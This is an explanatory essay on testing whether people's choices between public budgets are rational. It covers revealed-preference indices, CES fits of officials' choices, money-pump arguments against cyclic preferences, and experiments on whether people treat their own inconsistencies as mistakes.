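On either set of figures, a random chooser would achieve a perfect record more than 5% of the time, so a perfect record is weak evidence about a single official. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, in *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, propose a test that assumes a person chooses at random unless the data give sufficient evidence that she approximately maximises utility. If the test's random choosers behaved like those in the officials' study, no official could pass it at the 5% level with ten rounds.

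The evidence about the officials as a group is better. In the main results, a quarter of random choosers scored 0.854 or less, but only about 5% of officials scored below 0.883. So at most about a fifth of the officials could have picked points at random in this way.

Naseer and colleagues also simulated officials who maximise a utility function with errors, using a formula in which errors that lose more utility are rarer. The real officials scored better than simulated officials with a low sensitivity to utility and worse than those with a higher sensitivity, so they behaved like people who pursue an aim imprecisely.

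### The CES family and complementary priorities

The CES functions, whose name stands for constant elasticity of substitution, have the form

u(x, y) = [αxᵖ + (1 − α)yᵖ]^(1/p).

The amounts that the two priorities receive are x and y. The weight α determines how much the first priority counts, and the power p, which the study writes as ρ, determines how readily the official substitutes one priority for the other. Suppose the priorities have equal weight, their prices are 1 and 2, and the official has 100 to spend. If p is 1, only the total matters, so she buys 100 units of the cheaper priority. As p approaches 0, she comes closer to spending half her money on each, which buys 50 units of the first and 25 of the second. As p falls towards minus infinity, her utility approaches the Leontief form, in which only the smaller amount counts, and her purchases approach 33⅓ units of each.

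To test whether the officials' choices fit CES merely because they were orderly, Naseer and colleagues compared the officials with simulated people whose choices were random except that they satisfied GARP perfectly. The officials' median score was 0.930, against 0.815 for the simulated people. Between a quarter and a half of the officials reached 0.95, compared with fewer than 5% of the simulated people. CES is therefore a fair approximation for many officials, but hardly any fit it exactly, since even the 95th percentile of their scores was 0.993.

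For 754 of the 929 officials (81%), the estimated power was negative, so they treated their two priorities as complements. When one priority became relatively cheaper, these officials spent a smaller share of the money on it and a larger share on the other. At the median estimate of about −1.07, with equal weights and the prices above, an official would buy about 41 units of the cheaper priority and 29 of the more expensive one.

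This gives some support to the idea behind Leontief preferences, that people dislike leaving any important issue behind. But most officials were far from the Leontief extreme, and only 10.7% came close to it. The officials were also dividing money between two priorities they had just picked as the most important of nine, and they might divide it less evenly if they cared little about one of the issues.

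### Survey answers with an ideal point

GARP assumes that more is better, which makes sense for the officials because when one priority gets cheaper, they can have more of both. The assumption does not suit opinions on a scale, where a person may prefer to rate their agreement with a statement at 8 out of 10 rather than 6 or 10.

Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, adapted the test to such cases. In his Priced Survey Methodology, a person answers the questions freely, then answers them again many times under constraints that rule out her ideal answers. He tried it on 469 French respondents in June 2024, just after the European Parliament election. They rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that policies should support disadvantaged groups, and that policies should support groups that contribute to the economy. They then answered again in 19 constrained rounds.

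Suppose someone's free answers to two statements are 8 and 6. In one round, each point on the first statement might use 2 units of her budget and each point on the second 1 unit. Her free answers would use 22 units, but she gets only 18, so her answers x and y must satisfy 2x + y = 18. She can choose answers such as (6, 6), (7, 4) or (8, 2), but must agree less than she would like with at least one statement. In another round, she uses units for each point below 10 instead. At the same rates, her free answers would use 8 units, but she gets only 4, so 2x + y = 26 and she must agree more than she would like with at least one statement. Other rounds count up from 0 on one statement and down from 10 on the other.

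If we don't assume that more is better, a function that gives every answer the same utility fits any choices. Seror therefore requires that at every point a person chooses, utility rises towards her ideal on each question. If she picks (6, 6) from the line 2x + y = 18, her ideal cannot be (8, 4), because (7, 4) was available and is closer to that ideal on the first question and matches it on the second. Her ideal must be at least 6 on both questions or at most 6 on both. In rounds that count one scale from the bottom and the other from the top, the line slopes the other way, so her ideal must be at or above her choice on one question and at or below it on the other. Combining the rounds narrows down where her ideal can be.

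For each remaining candidate, a version of GARP checks whether the choices contradict one another. It treats a chosen answer as at least as good as everything else on the line and better than everything on the side away from the ideal. Choices that maximize a concave utility function satisfying multi-dimensional single-peakedness always pass both steps, so a person who fails either step cannot have such a function.

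Seror measured consistency with the Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of rounds that fit a common ideal. The CCEI was hard to use because it shrinks every budget towards one fixed origin, and his lines start from different corners of the scale. The Houtman–Maks index averaged 0.82, or between 15 and 16 of the 19 rounds, and for 6% of respondents every round fitted. The choices also located the ideal closely. For the median respondent, only 3 of 441 possible answers fitted the largest number of rounds.

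Seror simulated 100 random choosers for each respondent, and none fitted in every round, so a perfect record is informative. But to judge an average of 0.82, readers would need to know the average for random choosers, which could be fairly high. If a person's ideal is (8, 6), any point between (6, 6) and (8, 2) on the line 2x + y = 18 passes the first step, and a random pick lands there 40% of the time. The researcher can also choose whichever ideal fits the most rounds when calculating the index.

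At most about a quarter of the French respondents fitted single-peaked preferences in 90% of their rounds, whereas 91% of participants in the three-issue budget poll did so on at least 90% of questions. But the French task was much harder, because respondents had to place a pair of linked sliders and the index counts a narrow miss as a complete failure. For example, a pick of (5.9, 6.2) would fail if the respondent's ideal were (8, 6). Respondents also were not paid for consistent answers, so Seror cannot separate unusual preferences from confusion or lack of effort.

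### Why few people fit a named formula

At least half of the officials had a perfect CCEI, but only 41.8% of participants in the polls comparing two utility models gave answers that matched one of the models on all ten questions. These results are compatible because the tests differ in how much researchers can adjust the utility function to fit each person.

GARP allows any increasing utility function, and a different one for each official. The CES family is narrower, but researchers still fit two numbers, a power and a weight, to each official's choices. Suppose one official always spends 60% of the money on education and another always spends 80%. Both fit CES perfectly, with powers near 0 and weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If researchers had fixed the weight at one half in advance, neither official's choices would have fit.

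The five models in the budget polls leave nothing to fit once a participant has entered her ideal budget.

The closest equivalent of GARP in the polls is the check for cycles, which 91% of participants passed. Also requiring utility to be increasing would not change the result. All the budgets sum to 100, so a budget that gives more to one issue must give less to another.

The scores also treat errors differently. An official who weights her two priorities equally, has a power near 0, and faces prices of 1 and 2 does best by choosing (50, 25). Any choice on her budget line from (35, 32.5) to (65, 17.5) gives her at least as much utility as she could have reached with 95% of the money, so a cutoff of 0.95 would allow all of these choices. In a budget poll, a contrary answer counts as a full mismatch, however little the participant loses by it.

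Formulas with no fitted parameters can describe many people when the choice is simple. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 40 students always kept everything, 25 always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. These three rules exactly matched the choices of 43% of the students. However, Andreoni and Miller identified the rules after looking at the choices, and students could follow any of them with little or no arithmetic. A participant in the budget polls who wanted to follow ℓ2 would have had to compare sums of squared gaps across four issues.

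## Whether inconsistent choice is irrational

Calling a participant irrational means that her preferences do not make sense together, whatever she values, and not just that a theorist did not expect her choices. The tests can reveal four kinds of failure, which should be judged differently. Her choices may not fit a named formula, or she may choose a budget farther from her own ideal, answer the same question differently twice, or choose in a cycle.

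### Missing a formula or moving away from the ideal

Choosing differently from what a utility formula predicts is not a sign of irrationality. In the polls that compared two utility models, the models predicted opposite answers to every question, so someone who followed Leontief preferences perfectly contradicted ℓ1 on all ten. If that were irrational, every possible set of answers would be irrational, because each answer contradicts one of the models. ℓ1 is a theorist's guess about what residents care about, and a resident who worries more about schools than about cultural events has no reason to follow it. She would be making a mistake only if she had adopted the formula as her own aim, like an official who promises to minimise the total gap from an agreed plan and then picks the budget with the larger gap.

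Choosing a budget farther from the ideal looks worse, because the participant named the ideal herself. In the poll on star-shaped utility, 12% of answers favoured a random budget over a mixture of that budget and the participant's ideal. Near ties explain only some of these answers. When Amster and colleagues disregarded questions in which the mixture was at most a fifth of the way to the ideal, only ten more people counted as fully consistent. The other 34 of the 84 had chosen the random budget at least once when the mixture was closer to their ideal than that.

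A person can have a good reason to prefer one budget to another that is closer to her ideal. Suppose her ideal is 30 for defence, 30 for education and 40 for health, because a new hospital costs 40 and any smaller sum for health would buy nothing. She then prefers (50, 50, 0) to (40, 40, 20), even though the second budget is halfway between the first and her ideal. The 20 for health would be wasted, and she would rather spend it on defence and education. Her choices fit a utility function in which health spending below 40 adds nothing.

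The polls described ministries and services rather than single projects with a fixed price, so few participants probably reasoned like this. Haste or a poorly considered ideal is a more likely explanation. But we cannot tell from the choice alone whether a participant was careless or had the hospital in mind, so we would need to ask her why she made it before calling her irrational.

In the attention checks, some participants rejected the budget they had entered as their ideal. This is a more direct contradiction, but a slip or a hastily entered ideal can explain it.

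### Answering the same question differently

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines preferring A to B as ranking A at least as high as B without ranking B at least as high as A. By this definition, nobody can prefer A to B and B to A at the same time. If a participant picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday, she has changed her preference, made a slip, or never had a strict preference between them.

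A person can choose inconsistently between budgets without having incoherent preferences. She may have thought of something new overnight, or she may have no preference between the budgets, in which case she does nothing wrong by picking either. If she keeps changing her mind, she may end up worse off, as a city does if it cancels a building project and restarts it a year later. But that harm comes from changing her preferences over time, and her preferences at each moment may still be coherent.

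A reversal is therefore weaker grounds for a charge of irrationality than a cycle, whose three preferences can all exist at once.

### A cycle from a simple rule

Consider these three budgets:

| Budget | Defence | Education | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Someone who prefers whichever budget gives more to two of the three ministries chooses budget A over budget B, because A gives more to defence and health. She chooses B over C, because B gives more to defence and education, and C over A, because C gives more to education and health. She has applied her rule correctly each time and would give the same answers if asked again.

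This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with ministries in place of voters. Each ministry ranks the three budgets consistently by how much it receives, but majority comparisons between the budgets do not produce a consistent ranking. The rule ignores how much each ministry gains or loses. In every comparison, the budget she picks gives one ministry 20 more than the other budget does, a second 10 more, and the third 30 less.

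The budget polls could hardly have detected this rule. The poll that checked for cycles compared budgets that differed only in which ministry received the extra money. Each budget was therefore better for one ministry, and the rule favoured neither budget. The low number of cycles in that poll is not evidence that people avoid such rules when all three amounts differ.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that other people can exploit anyone who has them. Suppose the person with the two-of-three rule controls the budget, which is currently A, and a lobbyist can arrange changes to it. He offers to replace A with C, then C with B, and she agrees both times. Finally he offers to replace B with 49, 19, 29, which is A after he has taken one unit from each ministry as a fee. She accepts because this still gives defence and health more than B does,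 and she ends up with her original budget minus three units.

The fee could be far larger. By her rule, 31, 0, 21 is also better than B, so the lobbyist could keep 48 of the 100 units.

One objection is that she can avoid this if she knows all the offers in advance and works backwards from the last one. She knows that if she had B, she would go on to accept 49, 19, 29. Since she prefers C to 49, 19, 29, she accepts C, refuses B and pays nothing.

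Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version, and gives another in which the lobbyist asks for his fee first. She again starts with A and receives up to three offers, one at a time. The process ends if she accepts one.

| Offer | What she would end up with if she refused | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Replace A with 49, 19, 29 | B | Accept |
| Replace A with B | C | Accept |
| Replace A with C | A | Accept |

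The table is easiest to read from the bottom. If the offer of C came, she would accept it, because she prefers C to A. She would therefore accept B when it is offered, because she knows that refusing it means getting C, and she prefers B to C. When the lobbyist asks for his fee, she knows that refusing means getting B, and she prefers 49, 19, 29 to B. So here her foresight leads her to pay at once, although she could have kept A by refusing everything.

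A critic may reply that refusing the fee would be irrational on this account, so she has no grounds to trust her own judgement about what she would do afterwards. Gustafsson answers with a proof by contradiction that relies on her judgement only while she has made no irrational choice. Suppose she could rationally refuse both the fee and B. She would still be rational when offered C, and would accept it. Refusing B would then mean choosing C over B, which goes against her preference. So if she can rationally refuse the fee, she must accept B next. But then refusing the fee means choosing B over 49, 19, 29, which also goes against her preference, so she cannot rationally refuse the fee.

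Besides this use of foresight, the argument has five premises:

- If she prefers one budget to another, she would still prefer it after some small loss.
- At each offer, only the options still open to her matter.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free.
- Someone could really face such a series of offers.
- If a set of preferences would force a person to act irrationally in any possible situation, it is irrational to have those preferences in every situation.

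### Objections to the premises

She could keep the lobbyist from profiting by refusing to pay for any change. Gustafsson replies that a person who really prefers one budget to another prefers it by some margin, so she must be willing to pay something, perhaps a tiny amount, to get it. The two-of-three rule clearly meets this condition, but a poll answer may not, because a participant who had to pick one of two budgets might not give up even one unit to get the one she picked. The lobbyist could then earn nothing from her.

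She could also decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the argument leaves out people who can commit themselves in this way, though it does not defend cyclic preferences. Sticking to the plan conflicts with the premise that only the options still open matter. When she is offered C, she can have C or A, and she prefers C. If she refuses because of her earlier decision, she acts against that preference. If the plan has made her prefer A to C, her preferences no longer form a cycle.

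Gustafsson rejects this defence, but I would not want the whole case to depend on it.

 Cities adopt multi-year budgets and then turn down changes that look attractive at the time, and few people would call them irrational for it.

A subtler policy is to avoid any step that could lead to a budget she would never pick from the full list. She would never pick 49, 19, 29 when A is on the list, so she refuses the fee. Gustafsson constructs another series of offers against this policy. Suppose she starts with a lottery that gives A, B and C an equal chance. The lobbyist first offers her the same lottery with one unit less for every ministry. If she refuses, the lottery is drawn, and he offers to swap the resulting budget for the one she prefers to it, minus two units for every ministry. She accepts under her rule, whichever budget was drawn.

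Refusing at the start therefore leaves her with an equal chance of each budget with two units missing from every ministry, whereas accepting removes only one unit from each. She would pick neither of these from the full list, so the policy cannot help her choose between them. She gives up one unit per ministry to avoid losing two, when she could have kept the original lottery without losing anything.

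Another objection is that she could never really have kept A, because she could not make her later self refuse C. Gustafsson accepts that paying the fee is sensible given her preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because they are why she cannot rely on herself to keep A.

Finally, an opinion poll involves no lobbyist, offers or fees. Gustafsson replies that a person's rationality should not depend on the situation she happens to be in, so it does not matter how unlikely the offers are. He does not claim that cyclic preferences tend to do harm. His reply succeeds if rationality is a matter of how preferences fit together. If it is a matter of how well a person's choices serve her aims in the life she actually leads, a cycle among hypothetical budgets does a poll respondent no harm. It could do a finance minister considerable harm, because she does receive one proposed amendment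 after another.

### Whether a cycle can have a good reason

Even if the money pump argument is sound, it applies to preferences, and a poll records only choices. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

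In one of Amartya Sen's examples, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple, she would have taken the first. This violates a standard consistency condition, that adding an option she does not choose should not change her choice. But her behaviour makes sense once we know that she wants an apple, just not the last one.

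The usual reply is that the options were poorly described. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving another, and her choices are consistent once the descriptions include this difference. The philosopher John Broome examined how far such redescription can go, using a traveller whose choices form a cycle. The traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering.

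The cycle disappears if staying at home as a coward and staying at home with nothing to fear are different options. He then ranks staying at home with nothing to fear first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

Redescribing the options can make any set of choices consistent. The person with the two-of-three rule could say that "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different budgets. To prevent this, Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and Gustafsson adopts a similar principle. The traveller may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about the bare fact that the alternative was Rome.

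This stops the excuses, but it also means accepting much of Sen's view, because someone has to judge which differences a person may reasonably care about, and that judgment cannot be based on her choices alone.

Whether inconsistent choices between budgets are irrational depends on whether one of the budgets is already in place. If B were the current budget, moving to A would take 30 from schools that had planned to spend it. If C were the current budget, moving to A would take 20 from hospitals and 10 from schools. A resident could reasonably care about who loses money they were relying on, so A would be a different outcome in the two cases. In the polls, neither budget in a pair was the current one and nobody stood to lose anything, so a participant whose choices formed a cycle would need some other reason for them.

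Regret is a possible reason when the outcome depends on chance. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, illustrate this with three lotteries whose prizes, in euros, depend on the same random draw:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Z | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Someone who hates to miss a much larger prize may choose Y over X, to avoid getting 5 when she could have had 14, and Z over Y, to avoid getting 3 when she could have had 9. But she may choose X over Z, to avoid getting 9 when she could have had 24. In an earlier experiment that used the same lotteries with prizes of half these amounts, in pounds, 21 of 100 people chose in exactly this cycle.

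Economists disagree about whether it is rational to let regret guide a choice. If it is, "5 after turning down 14" is a different outcome from "5", and the choices need not reveal cyclic preferences. The budget polls involved no chance, so this kind of regret cannot explain their cycles.

### Budgets that a person cannot compare

A person may also choose in a cycle because their preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of budgets they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that rational people with incomplete preferences can choose intransitively.

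A small improvement to one of two budgets can show whether a person finds them equally good or cannot compare them. Suppose a participant's ideal is 40, 30, 30, and she cannot decide between 60, 20, 20 and 20, 50, 30. Moving the first budget a fifth of the way to her ideal gives 56, 22, 22. If she found the original two equally good, she should prefer this new budget to 20, 50, 30. If she still cannot decide, Gustafsson would say that she has a preferential gap.

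Forcing her to choose can then produce a cycle:

| Options | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 56, 22, 22 or 60, 20, 20 | 56, 22, 22 | Closer to her ideal |
| 60, 20, 20 or 20, 50, 30 | 60, 20, 20 | None, she had to pick |
| 20, 50, 30 or 56, 22, 22 | 20, 50, 30 | None, she had to pick |

She has only one preference among these budgets, so her preferences cannot form a cycle. Yet no utility function fits her three choices, even one that allows ties, because the improved budget would have to be both better than the original and no better than it. Participants had to choose in the polls, so the results cannot distinguish someone like her from someone with cyclic preferences.

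Gustafsson thinks that incomplete preferences are irrational too, and looks for a money pump against them. Suppose someone has A, cannot compare it with B, and swaps A for B. If she also cannot compare B with a slightly worse version of A, she may then swap B for that and end up worse off than when she started. But her preferences don't require either swap, and if she stops at B, she has paid no fee. This case is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences, which require her to pay for every swap.

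On Mandler's account, she can also protect herself by keeping what she has unless she prefers the alternative. If she has budget A and can't compare it with B, she keeps A, so nobody can lead her through B to a worse version of A. Her choices can look intransitive, because which of two incomparable budgets she keeps depends on which she had first, but she never ends up with something worse than she started with.

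The habit may still conflict with Gustafsson's premise that only the options still open matter. On this premise, if she somehow holds B and can trade it for a slightly worse version of A, what she gave up earlier should not affect her choice. Anyone who accepts this premise will find incomplete preferences harder to defend. But the dispute matters little for the polls, because participants held no budget that they could keep.

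### Whether people regard their violations as mistakes

Another approach is to ask the people making the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied whether people want their choices to follow standard rules of consistency, and what they do when they learn they have broken one. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students.

The participants first saw each rule as a diagram with coloured circles for lotteries, and decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose themselves. For example, if someone adopted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for her. Real money depended on the decision. To check that participants were not just agreeing to everything, the experimenters also offered the reverse of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you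 get C over A".

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked as likely to produce violations. Finally, those who had broken a rule they had adopted saw the rule and their choices side by side. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

On average, about 85% of people adopted each standard rule, and about 10% adopted each reverse rule. Adopting a rule did not make people any better at following it. Of those who adopted transitivity, 43% broke it at least once. The table shows what people did about their violations.

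| Rule they had adopted and broken | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left everything | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Same answer to the same question | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Same pick when an unchosen option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
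| Reverse of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

People who were shown a cycle or a reversal in their choices usually corrected it, and almost never gave up the rule. Sen's dinner guest breaks the rule about unchosen options out of politeness, by leaving the last apple. Participants choosing between lotteries had no such reason to break it, and most of them treated the violation as an error.

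Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data, giving each person equal weight regardless of how many violations they had. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit a standard rule with how often people changed them to fit its reverse. The difference was statistically clear only for transitivity and for the rule about unchosen options. They conclude that there is no evidence that people regard other violations, including different answers to the same question, as mistakes. That conclusion is too strong for repeated questions, because only 5% of participants had adopted the reverse rule, leaving seven violations for comparison. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a difference hard to detect.

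They also point out that in two of the three tests of transitivity, one lottery was clearly better than the others. A cycle in those tests was probably a lapse of attention, which is easy to recognise and correct. People might find it harder to give up a cycle among budgets that split money differently between schools and hospitals.

Their new online experiment, with 451 participants, tested only the rule about unchosen options. People who had adopted and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reverse rule. The result is in the same direction as the original, but participants left most violations uncorrected. Since 51% of participants had adopted the reverse rule, many may not have understood what they were adopting.

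Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran a similar experiment at the University of Bonn, with 237 people in the main analysis, but made several changes. They left out the reverse rules, which may make the standard rules look good by comparison. They used lotteries like X, Y and Z, where regret gives people a reason to break the rule. They let everyone review all their choices, not only people who had broken a rule they had adopted.

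A violation counted as a mistake if the person corrected it and wanted to follow the rule in the end, and as intentional if she kept violating the rule and did not want to follow it. About 70% of the violations in these two groups were intentional. For transitivity, the figure was 73%.

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had adopted the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the intentional share for transitivity fell to 43%, too close to the share of mistakes to say which was more common. Both ways of counting can bias the result. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out the people most likely to reject a rule, while the Bonn experiment counted anyone who had never adopted the rule and changed nothing during the review as violating it intentionally, even if they were tired or had no strong view.

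The published percentages imply that the person changed her mind about the rule during the review in only about 49 of the 167 intentional cases. In the other 118 or so, she had not wanted the rule in the first place. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a person may agree with a rule and still decline it because she expects to follow it anyway.

In another group of 112 people, Herweg and colleagues displayed the lotteries so that two pairs of questions were identical. About 27% of the group answered at least one of these pairs inconsistently, and 71% of the clear cases counted as intentional. These people probably saw little difference between the lotteries and no reason to go back and change anything. It is hard to believe that so many objected on principle to giving the same answer twice.

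Nobody has run such an experiment with budgets. Pollsters could show a participant the three choices that form her cycle and let her change one, keep them all, or say that she cannot compare some of the budgets. If she kept them all because each budget she picked was better for two of the three ministries, they could then ask whether she would really choose 31, 0, 21 over 30, 50, 20.

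## Whether choices are evidence of a stable utility

A city that wants to base a budget rule on poll answers has to assume that a utility function fitted to those answers also describes how residents judge budgets the poll didn't show them, and that it will still hold next month, when the council votes. Answers from one sitting give little support for either assumption, because many functions fit the same answers, a rule of thumb can produce them, and opinions may change. Contradictory answers are also weak evidence against a stable utility, because a person who has one can still make mistakes.

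### Many functions for the same answers

Two people can always make the same choices and still value things differently. Kerr, Cullen and Hughey (2003), in *Environmental Budget Allocation*, asked New Zealanders to choose among three packages of changes to public spending. Any rise in total spending raised taxes by the same amount. Suppose one respondent gains 3 units of utility from each extra million for health and 2 from each extra million for education, and loses 1 for each extra million in taxes. Another gains 2 and 1, and loses nothing from taxes. Once the loss from taxes is subtracted, both gain 2 from each extra million for health and 1 from each extra million for education, so they choose the same package from any set. Kerr and colleagues could therefore estimate only the benefit of spending minus the loss from the taxes that fund it.

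An ideal budget is just as open to interpretation. Collewet and Koster (2023), in *Preference estimation from point allocation experiments*, reviewed studies in which people divide a fixed number of points among options. Researchers have interpreted such answers in several ways. If a person gives 60 to defence, 30 to education and 10 to health, the interpretations are:

| Interpretation of the points | What follows from 60, 30, 10 |
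|---|---|
| Order only | Defence ranks above education, and education above health |
| Differences in utility | Defence leads education by 30, and education leads health by 20 |
| Ratios of utility | Defence has twice the utility of education, which has three times that of health |
| Probabilities of choosing each option | Defence leads education by ln 2, or 0.69, and education leads health by ln 3, or 1.10 |

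The larger gap is between defence and education if the points show differences in utility, but between education and health if they are choice probabilities.

Collewet and Koster add that a person may choose her points by maximising a utility function over whole allocations. In one version she maximises the sum of qⱼVⱼ − ½qⱼ², where qⱼ is the amount for issue j and Vⱼ is a constant that reflects how much she values it. If the total is fixed and her ideal budget funds every issue, this function ranks budgets by their ℓ2 distance from the ideal, closest first. Another version uses entropy to represent a taste for variety. It replaces ½qⱼ² with qⱼ ln qⱼ and measures the amounts as shares of the total. Both functions can have their maximum at 60, 30, 10, but the first ranks 60, 38, 2 above 50, 30, 20, while the second reverses that order. A person's ideal budget therefore doesn't determine how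 she ranks the others.

A person may also answer consistently without weighing the amounts. If she always chooses the budget with more for schools, her choices contain no cycle and fit a function equal to the schools' share. But she would probably not prefer a budget of 5, 90, 5, where the middle number is the schools' share, to her own ideal of 30, 40, 30, so the function would probably predict that choice wrongly. The polls on star-shaped utility could detect this shortcut, but the poll that checked for cycles could not. Because each poll had its own sample, the results do not show how many people would pass both tests.

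### What counts as an error

Random error can reconcile contradictory answers with a utility function, but researchers disagree about what the error is. Collewet and Koster list mistakes by the respondent, measurement errors by the researcher, and features of the options that the respondent cares about but the researcher did not observe. If a participant's choices contradict ℓ2 only when a budget cuts health, she may have a stable utility that gives health more weight, in which case the error is in the researcher's formula.

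With enough error, any utility function is compatible with any set of answers. Researchers can therefore test whether a participant has a particular utility function only if they set a limit on the error rate in advance or measure it separately, for example by repeating questions.

### A summary of choices or a state of mind

Philosophers and economists also disagree about what a utility function describes. Under revealed preference theory, a person's preferences are patterns in her choices, and a utility function summarises them. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, rejects this and holds that preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations", meaning that a person ranks the options, as she understands them, by everything that matters to her choice. The ranking need not be well informed or carefully considered.

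One argument for this mental view is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A participant who picks a budget with 20 for health may think the money pays for hospitals, when it mostly pays for administration. We can infer her preference from her choice only if we know what she believed. A person can also have preferences about things she never gets to choose, such as which budget the council will pass. And if preferring a budget were the same as choosing it, her preference could not explain her choice.

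Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the argument from beliefs shows only that a theorist must consider some mental states when describing the options. Once we know what the participant took "20 for health" to cover, her preferences between options described that way can still be a matter of behaviour. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the objection about explanation by arguing that we can explain something by fitting it into a pattern with many other facts, without identifying a cause. A single function that covered someone's answers about ministries, taxes and charities would then help to explain each answer.

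Both replies are still disputed. Beck, in *The specter of revealed preference theory* (2024), argues that the recent philosophical defences all fail. Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), rejects Hausman's account, arguing that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference.

The two views differ on the 69 people whose poll answers contained no cycle. If a utility function only summarises choices, each of them has one for the budgets they compared, because one fits. If it describes how a person evaluates budgets, their answers are evidence of that evaluation but could mislead. Someone without a cycle might have followed a shortcut, and someone with a cycle might have had a clear ranking and clicked the wrong button. But a city needs to know what people would choose between other budgets and at later dates, and on either view researchers have to check whether the pattern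 continues.

### Preferences formed while answering

Many psychologists doubt that there is a settled ranking to find. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the classic evidence in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Each pair contained a safer bet and a riskier one with almost the same expected value. When people chose between the two, many took the safer bet, but when they named a price for each, they usually priced the riskier one higher. Of 173 participants, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. No single ranking fits both sets of answers. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

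Choices about public spending can show the same effect. In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes for Israel. One would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of the people who chose between them took the more expensive programme. Other participants saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who wrote $40 million for the more expensive programme, for example, implied that she would reject it at $55 million. Fewer than one in ten gave an amount that implied a preference for the more expensive programme at the original costs.

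Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, and that the method of asking influences the result. The budget polls combine two methods, since participants type in an ideal budget and then choose between pairs. The polls cannot show how often the two methods give different ideals, because the attention checks exclude anyone who chooses another budget over the one they typed in.

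Constructed preferences can still look orderly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered considerably more, although the number was irrelevant to what the products were worth. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines, so their relative valuations made sense.

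The same could happen in a budget poll. A participant might type 40, 30, 30 as her ideal budget without much thought, and the system then reminds her of it before she compares other budgets. She can pass the test of star-shaped utility by choosing whichever budget is closer to it, even if she would have typed a different ideal the day before. A poll could check this by hiding the ideal budget during the comparisons and asking for it again at the end.

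Some economists reply that people have underlying preferences and discover them through practice, as Charles Plott proposed in the 1990s. This is plausible for things people buy often and can learn from. It is less plausible for public budgets, because residents rarely divide one and get no feedback on whether they would have liked the result.

### Round ideal budgets

The ideal budgets that participants entered suggest that many of them were approximate. Amster and colleagues list the most common ones:

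| Issues | Ideal budget | Times entered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40, 30, 30 | 445 |
| 3 | 50, 25, 25 | 284 |
| 3 | 50, 30, 20 | 176 |
| 3 | 50, 20, 30 | 146 |
| 3 | 60, 20, 20 | 131 |
| 4 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 128 |
| 4 | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 96 |
| 5 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 57 |

With three issues, a participant who uses multiples of 5 and funds at least two issues can choose from 228 budgets. The eleven most common budgets account for at least 60% of the three-issue observations. The rule about multiples of 5 forces some rounding, but it does not explain why so many people chose 40, 30, 30 when they could have entered 45, 30, 25.

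Amster and colleagues compare the pattern with the 1/N rule, a tendency to divide money evenly among the options offered, which Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler studied in pension savings. Participants could not divide the budget evenly among three issues in multiples of 5, but 253 of them entered one of the three closest budgets, such as 35, 35, 30. If people divide evenly because of the number of issues listed, a poll that split education into schools and universities would raise education's total share even if people's priorities had not changed.

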